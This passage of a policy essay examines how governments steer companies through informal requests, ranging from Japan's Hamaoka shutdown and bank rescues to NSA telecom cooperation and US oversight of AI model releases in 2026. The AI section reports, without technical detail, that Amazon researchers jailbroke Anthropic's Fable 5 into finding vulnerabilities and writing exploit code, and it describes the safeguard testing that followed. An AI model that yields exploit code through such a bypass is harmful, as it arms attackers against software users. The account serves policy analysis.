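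Chubu now had to replace the lost electricity. Its chairman flew to the Middle East on a buying trip before the second board meeting, according to a Japan Times report relayed in the University of Chicago's *Featured Topics*. He was presumably looking for fuel for the company's other power stations. The shutdown also put customers at risk of power shortages in a region where Toyota, Honda and Suzuki had factories.

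The shutdown also lasted far longer than the two to three years the government had suggested, as reported in The Japan Times' *Hamaoka nuclear plant successfully closed* (2011). Chubu had hoped to restart soon after strengthening its defences, but the reactors were still off more than a decade later. By then, any restart formally needed approval from a new nuclear regulator under stricter rules. A company that agrees to a temporary stop can't count on restarting under the old rules.

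Experts disagreed over whether Kan was right. Kenji Sumita, a professor emeritus of nuclear engineering at Osaka University, called the request too abrupt. *Chubu Electric to halt reactors in line with Kan request* quotes him as saying that the grounds and timing were hard to understand, and that Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission should have discussed the matter first. Keiji Kobayashi, who had taught nuclear engineering at Kyoto University, had wanted the plant shut immediately because he saw no guarantee that the planned sea wall would be high or strong enough. CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, called the shutdown the obvious conclusion. It noted that Chubu had decided in 2008 to retire reactors 1 and 2 because strengthening them to meet the revised earthquake standards would have cost too much, yet had kept the others running.

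Sumita's question about timing is fair, because the earthquake risk was already known. *Waiting for Doomsday*, an article about people living near the plant, notes that Kan said the authorities had long accepted it. Fukushima had changed the government's view of what an earthquake and tsunami could do to a reactor. That was a good reason to act but a weaker reason to skip the commission, which could have met during the three days Chubu's board took to decide.

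If Chubu had wanted to resist, the Act would have done little to help. Kan had stated his purpose and the action he wanted, as Article 35 requires. The right to ask for guidance to stop did not exist in 2011, and it would not have helped anyway, because the government was not accusing the company of breaking the law.

### Requests during the pandemic

Hamaoka involved one request to one company, but during the COVID-19 pandemic Japan had to ask hundreds of thousands of businesses to change how they worked, and to keep asking for well over a year. After the government declared a state of emergency in April 2020, prefectural governors asked bars, restaurants, gyms and other businesses to close or shorten their hours. A special law on epidemics authorised these requests but set no fines for refusal.

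Most businesses complied at first. The governors' main way to press the rest was to name them publicly, which the law allowed. Osaka did so that April with several pachinko parlours, which are gambling halls full of pinball-like machines. Naming a business hurts it only if its customers disapprove of what it is doing, and some of the named parlours attracted more customers because gamblers had learned which ones were open.

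Compliance appears to have weakened as the requests dragged on and businesses ran short of money. In February 2021 parliament amended the law so that governors could order a business to comply and have it fined if it refused. The request remained the first step, but the government no longer relied on it alone. A restaurant that closed at eight could lose customers to a bar across the street that stayed open. Chubu, by contrast, had to comply only once, with the whole country watching, and had no competitor ready to take its customers.

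In July 2021 Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister in charge of the pandemic response, said the government would have banks urge restaurants to comply if they kept serving alcohol against official requests. This was similar to what had happened to Taiji Sato, whose bank withdrew his credit after he tried to import cheap gasoline. Few restaurants could risk upsetting the bank they depended on to stay in business, even if they could have ignored a governor.

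The plan also exposed a weakness in the Act. Article 32 forbids officials from penalising a firm for refusing guidance, but here the pressure would have come from a private bank acting on a separate government request. Officials could have said that they had done nothing to the restaurant themselves. The governors' own requests, to the extent that they counted as guidance, were outside the chapter anyway because it exempts local governments.

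Nishimura withdrew the idea almost at once after an outcry from the public and politicians in his own party, without a court having to rule on it. Sato's banker had approached him privately, but Nishimura announced his scheme at a press conference, so everyone could see it in time to object.

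## What did requests achieve in financial and security emergencies?

Nishimura wanted banks to put pressure on restaurants. In two American financial crises, officials went to the banks themselves, in 1998 to get them to rescue a hedge fund and in 2008 to make the largest ones take public money. In two security cases, by contrast, secrecy was part of what officials wanted. American telephone companies secretly helped the NSA after the attacks of September 2001, and British editors often hold back military secrets when a committee's secretary advises them to.

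### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment partnership for wealthy clients. It borrowed heavily to bet that unusual price gaps between securities would close. In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt, and the gaps widened around the world at the same time. On 2 September the fund told its investors that it had lost 52 percent so far that year and needed new capital.

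The New York Fed, the arm of the American central bank that deals with Wall Street, had no authority over the fund, LTCM. Its president told Congress in *Statement by William J. McDonough* (McDonough, 1998) why he stepped in anyway. LTCM had contracts with more than 75 other firms, and he expected that if it defaulted, they would all rush to sell at once and some might lose several billion dollars between them. He thought those losses alone did not justify getting involved. He mainly feared that falling prices would hit investors who had never dealt with the fund, and that some credit markets would stop working for a day or more.

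Early on Tuesday 22 September his officials met Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, and the Swiss bank UBS soon joined them. Two working groups considered taking over the fund's bond and share positions but decided it wasn't feasible. A third drafted a plan for the creditors to jointly invest new money, and 13 firms discussed it that evening. The talks broke off for about two hours on Wednesday while LTCM considered a rival offer from another group of investors. They resumed when that offer lapsed, and by early evening 14 firms had agreed to the plan, which used no government money. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999), which counts 13 firms, says they contributed $3.6 billion and received 90 percent of the fund.

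Two firms declined to contribute. McDonough did not name them, but later accounts identify them as Bear Stearns, which processed LTCM's trades, and the French bank Crédit Agricole. Three others paid less than the remaining eleven. The refusals and smaller payments support McDonough's claim that no Fed official pressured anyone, though it is harder to say how free the contributing firms felt to refuse. The Fed supervised several of the banks in the room, and few banks would want their supervisor to see them decline to join a rescue.

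The firms also had their own reasons to contribute. The biggest creditors would probably have lost far more than the average trading partner if LTCM had defaulted, and all of them would have suffered if markets had frozen. The average loss alone would not explain the roughly $300 million that each of the eleven larger contributors put in, since a hypothetical $5 billion loss across 75 trading partners would have averaged about $67 million. The firms were also buying a stake that might recover its value, and they had their money back within about two years.

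Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, asked why the federal government should use its influence to help a private investor. The rival offer for LTCM, which later accounts trace to Warren Buffett, is some reason to take his question seriously. McDonough suspended his own talks so that LTCM's partners could consider the offer, but they let it lapse, knowing that bankers gathered by the Fed were working on another deal that would leave the existing owners with a tenth of the fund. The Fed probably made a sale to Buffett less likely, though it is hard to blame officials for keeping a second plan ready.

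Officials had to defend themselves to Congress eight days after the deal. On 1 October, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan told a House committee that the Fed had only tried to make an orderly private settlement more likely (Greenspan, *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, 1998). He also argued that the fund's failure could have damaged many economies (CNNfn, *Fed chief defends bailout*, 1998). McDonough testified the same day and returned the following March to discuss what the Fed had learned.

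### Nine banks on one afternoon, 2008

By October 2008 the largest banks were in danger. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed in September, and banks had become reluctant to lend to one another. Congress let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets. On 13 October Treasury officials told the Financial Stability Oversight Board, which oversaw the spending, that they proposed to use the money to buy shares in banks (*FINSOB Minutes October 13 2008*, 2008). The same day the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, called in the heads of nine banks and pressed them to take part. The banks agreed to sell the Treasury $125 billion of preferred stock, according to the OCC (2008), a federal bank regulator.

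Paulson wanted all nine banks to take the money because a bank that took it alone would have looked weak to investors. The strongest banks had the least to gain and were the most likely to refuse, so the Treasury prepared for refusals. International Business Times' *Paulson in 2008 told bank CEOs they would be forced to accept* (2009) reported that Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group, had obtained Paulson's talking points through a freedom-of-information request. He was to tell the executives that their banks must be central to any solution. If they found the capital unappealing, he was to warn them that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance", according to a Bloomberg report that the blogger Mwangaguhunga (2009) reposted.

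In public, officials described the deal very differently. The next day, they called the programme voluntary in a statement released by the Federal Reserve (2008). Paulson (2008) said the nine banks were healthy institutions acting for the good of the economy. The talking points were a script, so they don't prove what he said at the meeting. But by later accounts, Richard Kovacevich, the chairman of Wells Fargo, objected that his bank did not need the money. He still signed, and none of the other eight banks refused.

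The new law allowed the Treasury to buy shares but did not require any bank to sell them. American regulators can order a bank to raise capital, but normally only after finding that it needs more, and the bank can normally look for private investors first. The script relied on this real power but exaggerated it, because Paulson's staff wrote the same warning for all nine banks, whatever their condition.

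The law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring called this approach "regulation by deal" in a 2009 article with that title. *Puzzled by the government's response to the financial crisis?* (Davidoff, 2008) describes a team led by investment bankers that stretched its statutory authority to make one improvised deal after another. Once a bank has signed a contract, officials no longer have to show that they could have ordered it to do the same thing. *Transactional Administration* (2018) defends the crisis deals as a necessary way around the duties that constrain the government when it acts by ordinary means, such as consulting the public on new rules, compensating owners whose property it takes, and respecting shareholders' rights.

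The blog post *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis* contrasts two views of how far the law constrained officials. Davidoff and Zaring saw legal constraints, while the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule and a colleague thought the executive and the Fed had exploited "black and gray holes", areas that the law does not reach or reaches only in form. Each side is right about a different part of the October meeting, because the Treasury found a statute that let it spend the money, but no statute governed how hard Paulson could push.

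The banks survived, and most of the nine had repaid the money by the end of 2009. It is hard to attribute their survival to the capital alone, because the government announced a guarantee of new bank debt on the same day, and Citigroup needed a second rescue within six weeks. Paulson wanted the banks to lend the money rather than hoard it, but their contracts set no lending targets. In February 2009, after the banks had signed, Congress changed the terms by imposing tighter limits on their executives' pay.

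In October 2009 a government inspector criticised Paulson's claim that all nine banks were healthy, reporting that officials had doubted the condition of some at the time. None of the nine banks sued, so no court decided whether the pressure was lawful. A company that has signed a deal and still depends on its regulator has little reason to sue. A large shareholder of the insurer AIG did sue over the government's separate rescue of that company. In 2015 a judge found that the government had exceeded its powers but awarded no damages, and in 2017 an appeals court held that the claim belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to bring it.

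### Telephone companies after September 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept certain international calls and emails to and from the United States without court approval, and to collect records of Americans' calls in bulk. The agency needed help from the companies that ran the networks, and a secret court created by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 could already order them to give it. In an emergency the attorney general could start surveillance first and go to the court afterwards. Officials considered this process too slow, and the court might not have approved collection on such a scale.

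The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that officials had instead sent the companies letters at regular intervals, each stating that the president had authorised the programme. All but one also stated that the attorney general had found the programme lawful. The exception, which covered less than sixty days, cited the president's own counsel.

American wiretap law protects a company that helps without a court order if the attorney general, or one of certain other law-enforcement officials, certifies in writing that no warrant is needed. The president's counsel is not one of those officials, so a company that kept helping during those weeks was relying on an assurance that did not meet the law's requirement, which could have exposed it to expensive lawsuits.

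The best-known refusal is Qwest's. In May 2006 USA Today, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA customers' call records and that Qwest had not. Verizon and BellSouth disputed the story, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that those two companies had provided records. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, then said Nacchio had refused after learning that the government had no warrant and did not want to seek one. Nacchio also claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest by withholding contracts. This is weak evidence of retaliation because he made the claim while fighting insider-trading charges, on which a jury convicted him in 2007. He also dated the NSA's first approach to February 2001, before the September 11 attacks.

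After the press revealed the programme in December 2005, customers filed about forty lawsuits against the companies. The government argued that the cases would expose state secrets, so the companies could not produce the letters that might have cleared them. The 1978 Act set minimum damages of $1,000 for each person unlawfully surveilled. If a court had awarded that amount to ten million customers, the damages would have totalled $10 billion.

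Congress ended the cases in July 2008 by telling judges to dismiss a claim if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written request. The request had to say that the president had authorised the work and that the work was lawful, but it no longer mattered which official had judged it lawful. A judge dismissed the lawsuits in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

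Supporters of the immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith after a terrible attack, and that others would hesitate in the next emergency if Congress left these ones liable. Opponents replied that the law was meant to make companies hesitate, because they protected their customers by insisting on a court order. The supporters' case is good for the first few weeks but much weaker for the following years, when the government had ample time to go to the court or ask Congress for new powers.

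Immunity for the companies left customers with very little legal recourse. Two lawyers for an Islamic charity won damages from the government in 2010, but an appeals court overturned the award in 2012 because the law they had sued under did not allow such a claim against the United States. The programme's security benefit is uncertain. Five inspectors general reported in 2009 that its information had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

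The 2008 law also gave the government formal power, under court supervision, to make companies help with surveillance of foreigners abroad. Yahoo had already challenged an order issued under a temporary version of that power. It lost, but it got a ruling from judges, which Qwest could not get on a request it had declined.

### How Britain asks editors to keep secrets

Britain has a standing committee for requests to the media, the Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee. A senior defence official chairs it, and a journalist or media executive serves as vice-chair. The committee's *How the system works* lists four government members and seventeen from the media, including the BBC and several newspaper bodies. The committee's five standing notices describe the kinds of information the government wants protected, such as details about special forces. Officials can't add or change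 a notice without the media members' consent.

An editor with a sensitive story first contacts the committee's secretary (a retired brigadier) or the deputy on duty. The secretary consults officials if necessary and advises on what to leave out. The editor can ignore some or all of the advice because the notices have no legal force. They also don't cover information that is already widely public. The DSMA Committee's *What is meant by 'slapping a D-Notice on' something?* explains that the committee does not issue notices for particular incidents, although newspapers sometimes write of the government "slapping a D-notice" on a story. The secretary can, however, send editors a confidential letter on a specific matter.

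According to a DSMA Committee summary (2026), the secretariat received 52 requests for advice in the six months to mid-April 2026: 19 from the media, 17 from officials and 16 from the public. None concerned cyber matters. The summary has no figures for how often editors followed the advice, so most of the evidence that the system works comes from examples the secretary chose.

Some requests achieved impressive results. In 2025 reporters found weak points in the fences around air force bases, after activists had broken into one at Brize Norton. The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2025) record that the editor ran the story without naming the bases or showing where the gaps were. Readers still learned that security was poor. Another journalist gave up much more, dropping an article about how the intelligence agencies had gathered evidence against two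 men accused of spying for China. The public has no way to judge whether protecting that secret justified losing the article.

The system can also fail because officials don't use it properly. A government department declined to contribute to a documentary about the 2018 Salisbury poisonings, then objected some 15 months later, when the film was nearly finished, that it would show secret decontamination techniques. The department considered its concerns too sensitive to explain to the secretariat, so the secretariat could not advise the producers. The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026) also record that members of the armed forces had shot the footage and that it had been online for more than eight years. Channel 4 broadcast the film.

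A more serious problem arose from a leak of data about Afghans who had asked to move to Britain, many of whom had worked with British forces. The file covered more than 33,000 applicants (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *MoD v Global press summary*, 2025). In August 2023 the Ministry of Defence learned that someone had posted part of it on Facebook. Officials feared that the Taliban would use it to find and kill people. Two media groups knew about the leak and agreed not to publish after the government explained the danger (Chamberlain, *Secretary of State for Defence v Persons Unknown*, 2023).

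Everyone who received the request had complied. The ministry still went to court, because other outlets might obtain the story and had not agreed to withhold it. Chamberlain, the judge who later took over the case, noted that Parliament has never given ministers a general power to stop publication on security grounds, so they must persuade a court each time. On 1 September another judge granted a super-injunction, which was more than the ministry had asked for. It forbade anyone who knew about the order to disclose either the order or the leak.

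The order lasted until July 2025. Journalists described its effects to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghan Data Breach and Resettlement Schemes* (2025) inquiry. Sam Greenhill of the Daily Mail thought secrecy had been right at first. But he and his colleagues could not warn Afghans whose names might be on the list, and ministers planned a resettlement programme costing billions of pounds without telling Parliament. The committee of MPs and peers that oversees the intelligence agencies did not get a briefing either. Chamberlain decided to lift the order in May 2024, but the government appealed and won. MPs questioned three former defence ministers about the affair in January 2026.

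Editors who had agreed to a request could have changed their minds and published as the danger receded, but doing so under the super-injunction would have risked prison. A review of the voluntary system recommended a neutral chair, who might help it judge when secrecy is no longer useful. The DSMA Committee's *What were the recommendations of the DPBAC and DA Notice review* says the government rejected the idea because it might have turned an advisory committee into one that settled disputes.

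### Why some firms agreed within a day

| Case | Firms asked | Did the officials supervise them? | Did they face the same loss? | Time to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM, 1998 | 16 | Several of them | Yes, from a market panic | Under a day after the first wider meeting |
| Nine banks, 2008 | 9 | Yes, through their regulators | Yes, though some were stronger | The same day |
| Telephone companies, from 2001 | A few large carriers | No, the NSA did not regulate them | No | Unclear |
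| DSMA notices | The British media | No | No | Varies by story |

Each of the two groups of bankers was small enough to fit in one room, where members could see whether the others agreed. This made it harder for a firm to leave the sacrifice to its competitors. The bankers also dealt with their regulators constantly, and a financial panic would have hurt all of them. Four cases can't show which of these conditions mattered most, because the bank cases had all three. Chubu Electric agreed to close Hamaoka within three days, even though no other company shared the burden, which suggests that dependence on the state can sometimes be enough.

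British editors had none of these reasons to comply, but they usually had less to give up than a bank that sold shares to the Treasury and so took on a demanding new investor. An editor could remove the name of an airfield and still publish the story.

Secrecy affected how soon anyone could challenge what officials had done. Congress questioned the Fed eight days after the LTCM deal. Paulson's talking points became public after about seven months, and the Afghan leak stayed secret for nearly two years after the ministry learned of it. Telephone customers did not learn about the NSA's programme for more than four years, and less than three years later they lost the right to sue the companies that had helped with it.

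## How did the US government steer AI model releases in 2026?

Until 2026 the US government had little say over when an AI model went on sale. On Donald Trump's first day back in office in January 2025, his administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement that developers submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). By June 2026 OpenAI was sending officials the names of the customers who would get its newest model first.

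### Alarm over Mythos and a cancelled ceremony

The change began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave a small consortium of companies, Project Glasswing, access to the model for defensive work but did not release it to the public. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and in effect announced a cyber weapon. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Sacks said this had made everyone very worried, though he granted that there was some truth in it.

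Officials first built on memorandums that the AI Safety Institute had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In early May 2026, the Commerce Department's standards institute announced that major technology companies would share unreleased models with the government for national-security testing by the AI Safety Institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Gold and Holmes report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website by 21 May.

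Meanwhile the White House was drafting an executive order to set up a regular review. On Wednesday 20 May it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it the following afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives were already flying in, the White House cancelled it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks had phoned Trump that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and help China catch up. This account of the call relies on unnamed sources. In public Trump said only that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead.

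Informal pressure evidently works in both directions. A private call stopped a policy that several agencies had spent weeks negotiating, and nobody had to publish a reason.

The draft order asked little of the companies. They could choose to show the government their most capable models before release, for up to 90 days in one version, though some companies wanted 14. But 90 days would have been a real burden. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, noted that developers had recently released six models within three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein were unsure whether CAISI could review so many, but they still wanted the order signed. Without it, they argued, officials would deal with developers case by case through back channels and overreact when something went wrong.

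Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, finds two notable changes from the May draft: the review period fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary gained a role in the consultations. The agencies had until 1 August to design the review, so the promised voluntary procedure did not exist for the first two months.

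The order's disclaimer of licensing was also narrow. Under the text in the Federal Register, it covers only the section on model reviews, which can't be read as authorising mandatory federal licensing or preclearance of AI models. A White House official later told Axios that the order bars any such requirement, but another section preserves every power that the law already gives to a department. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, ten days later.

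### The export-control order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

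Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. How much this mattered is disputed. Administration officials told Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the technique gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its position has some outside support. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

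The government seems to have made a request before it issued an order. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials telephoned on Friday 12 June and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, without giving details of the problem. The law firm HSF Kramer says the 90-minute deadline was part of the order, but Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. A source on the government's side said that Anthropic dismissed the concerns, and a senior official claimed the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Anthropic's side denied there was a retreat, and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

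All these people spoke anonymously and had reason to blame the other side. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sought an answer on the record from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked whether his department had asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily before it issued the order, and how long it had waited.

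The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that Friday afternoon and relied on formal legal powers. Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter.

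The House members understood it to be one of the department's "is informed" letters, which the department has often used to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

That breadth raised two legal doubts. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) questioned whether laws on transferring technology reach people who merely use it. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, but not a copy of the model. The House members asked whether the department had consulted other agencies or given public notice, both of which the 2018 export-control statute requires before the government controls an emerging technology.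 The controls lasted only 18 days, which gave a court little time to settle these questions.

### Why a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

Although the order on its face left Americans free to use both models, it cut off their access because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, giving a foreign national in the United States access to a technology counts as exporting it. In the commentary *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, the lawyer Hengesbaugh expected the rule to matter here, and Lutnick's letter did include deemed exports.

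Anthropic therefore couldn't comply just by blocking users in other countries. It would also have needed to know the nationality of every user in the United States, and it had no reliable way to check this in real time. Its own foreign employees lost access too. Business customers made the problem harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated systems, so a foreign contractor's request could reach Fable 5 without the contractor ever logging in to Anthropic. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, Anthropic turned the models off for everyone.

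In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that if the government applied this standard to every developer, nobody could release a new model, because no safeguards in the industry were perfect. The company supported letting officials block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

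### How Anthropic got the order lifted

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the main negotiators, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The company said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

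On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials could vet the organisations on the list, which they could not do with the public. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

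In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick listed three promises Anthropic had made in return (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

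In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to have staff on hand during the tests. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, supply computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

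These promises go further than the order in the letter of 12 June, which covered two named models, because they extend to models that Anthropic has not yet built. No statute required the company to make them. The department used a formal power to obtain a voluntary agreement, and Lutnick put the threat backing it in writing. The bargain resembles the one with the nine banks in 2008.

### The request to OpenAI

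A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the order against Anthropic, and had let officials preview the model. Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the launch: the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one that advises the president on science and technology. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

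Altman had already told senior officials about the plan for a limited release when Lutnick telephoned and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off, according to The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Axios' source gave a gentler account of what seems to be the same conversation, in which Lutnick only wanted to be sure of the testing and approvals. Both sources are unnamed. The difference between their accounts matters because Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic twelve days earlier.

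News of the request broke on Thursday 25 June, and OpenAI began the preview on Friday. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview", and said that it had told the government which partners were taking part. That is milder than the "customer by customer" approval in Altman's memo. The company told reporters that it sent names and the government gave feedback, which is somewhere between the two. About 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, got access at first.

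Altman was openly reluctant. He told staff that this was not the arrangement the company preferred for the long term, and he began a public post with "Bad news", adding that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

The preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. Late on 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July, and it did. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the launch the green light after more testing by CAISI. OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The White House official who disputed the term added that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company.

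The official was right about the law, but other people in and around the government spoke as if it did approve models. OpenAI said it had received a green light from the country's leadership, Smillie reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026). The week before, Lutnick had written on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

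### Did OpenAI comply because of what had happened to Anthropic?

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat against every future frontier model. He considers it certain that OpenAI took note. He also points to the Defense Department's campaign since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute, so OpenAI might have feared more than one kind of retaliation.

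OpenAI and the White House described the episode as cooperation. Altman spoke of a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Bessent. A White House official told CNN's Gold that the administration was working with AI companies on shared approaches.

The timing fits Conner's argument, but it fits a more benign explanation almost as well. According to Gold's source, the administration and OpenAI both considered GPT-5.6 to be on a par with Mythos. Officials would therefore have had a reason to make the request even if they had taken no action involving Anthropic, and OpenAI might have had a reason to accept it. OpenAI itself cited the limits of its tests as a reason for a phased release.

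The early talks only partly help the White House, because they show that OpenAI was willing to let officials see its model before 12 June but not that it was willing to hold the model back. Altman's post suggests that it wasn't, since he said the company had been planning an open launch.

OpenAI said it agreed to the preview because it was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Restricting a model would help make it more widely available only if releasing it freely would lead to something worse. OpenAI may have feared an export-control order, or only slower and less friendly treatment of its next model. Either way, its explanation implies that refusing would have had bad consequences, which fits Conner's account better than the White House's claim that the decision was entirely the company's.

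Anthropic's case offers a rough comparison. If the source on Anthropic's side is right, officials asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June, before any developer had seen export controls used in this way, and it didn't do so until the order arrived. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI for a limited launch, and OpenAI agreed. This is consistent with the order having frightened the industry, but the second request would have been easier to accept even without the order. Officials had asked Anthropic to recall a product already on the market, within 90 minutes and with no details, while OpenAI only had to postpone most of a launch after weeks of discussions.

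Complying also did OpenAI little harm. Fable 5 remained offline until 1 July, so OpenAI's customers could not switch to it for the first five days of the preview, and Altman expected the delay to last only a couple of weeks. *C* in the decision rule was therefore small, and a slight fear of retaliation or a modest wish for goodwill would have outweighed it. This makes the case a poor test of how frightened OpenAI was, and a request to shelve the model for six months would have been a better one.

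The order against Anthropic probably made OpenAI's agreement quicker and more certain. Only OpenAI's internal discussions of what a refusal might bring could show whether it would have refused without the order. Conner's larger claim does not depend on the answer. Every developer now knows that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market three days after its release.

Conner also writes that the administration was pressing other companies to join its reviews. Meta, whose leaders had been on the guest list for the May ceremony, is an obvious target. It builds advanced models, and if it stayed out, it could release one while OpenAI and Anthropic waited for officials to finish testing theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic would then lose customers. But joining a standing review is a larger concession than the one OpenAI made in June, when it agreed to hold back one finished model for a short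 time. A company that joins agrees to show officials models it has yet to build, under a framework that the administration reportedly completed in early August and did not publish. Pressure to join is also harder for outsiders to see than a request about a launch, because no product arrives late.

Several critics said this amounted to licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who could use the newest models. These criticisms fit the GPT-5.6 preview, since officials had a say over individual customers and published no criteria. They fit the public launch less well, because OpenAI could lawfully have launched without approval. A licence applicant can't go ahead without approval, but it usually gets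 written criteria and can appeal a refusal.

### What did the delay buy?

The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks against its own safeguards, searching for jailbreaks that would work across many kinds of request, but it did this before the preview, so the testing was not a result of the delay.

During the preview, human experts, including outside testers, kept trying to misuse the model in ways that automated attacks might miss, and CAISI ran its additional tests. The first customers could also report when the safeguards blocked legitimate work, which OpenAI had said was one purpose of the preview.

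If OpenAI had opened the model to everyone on 26 June as planned, human testing would have continued after the public launch. The delay allowed two weeks of that testing to happen before it. This helped because only about 20 vetted customers, rather than anyone with an account, could have used a serious jailbreak found during the preview. How much it helped depends on what the testers found.

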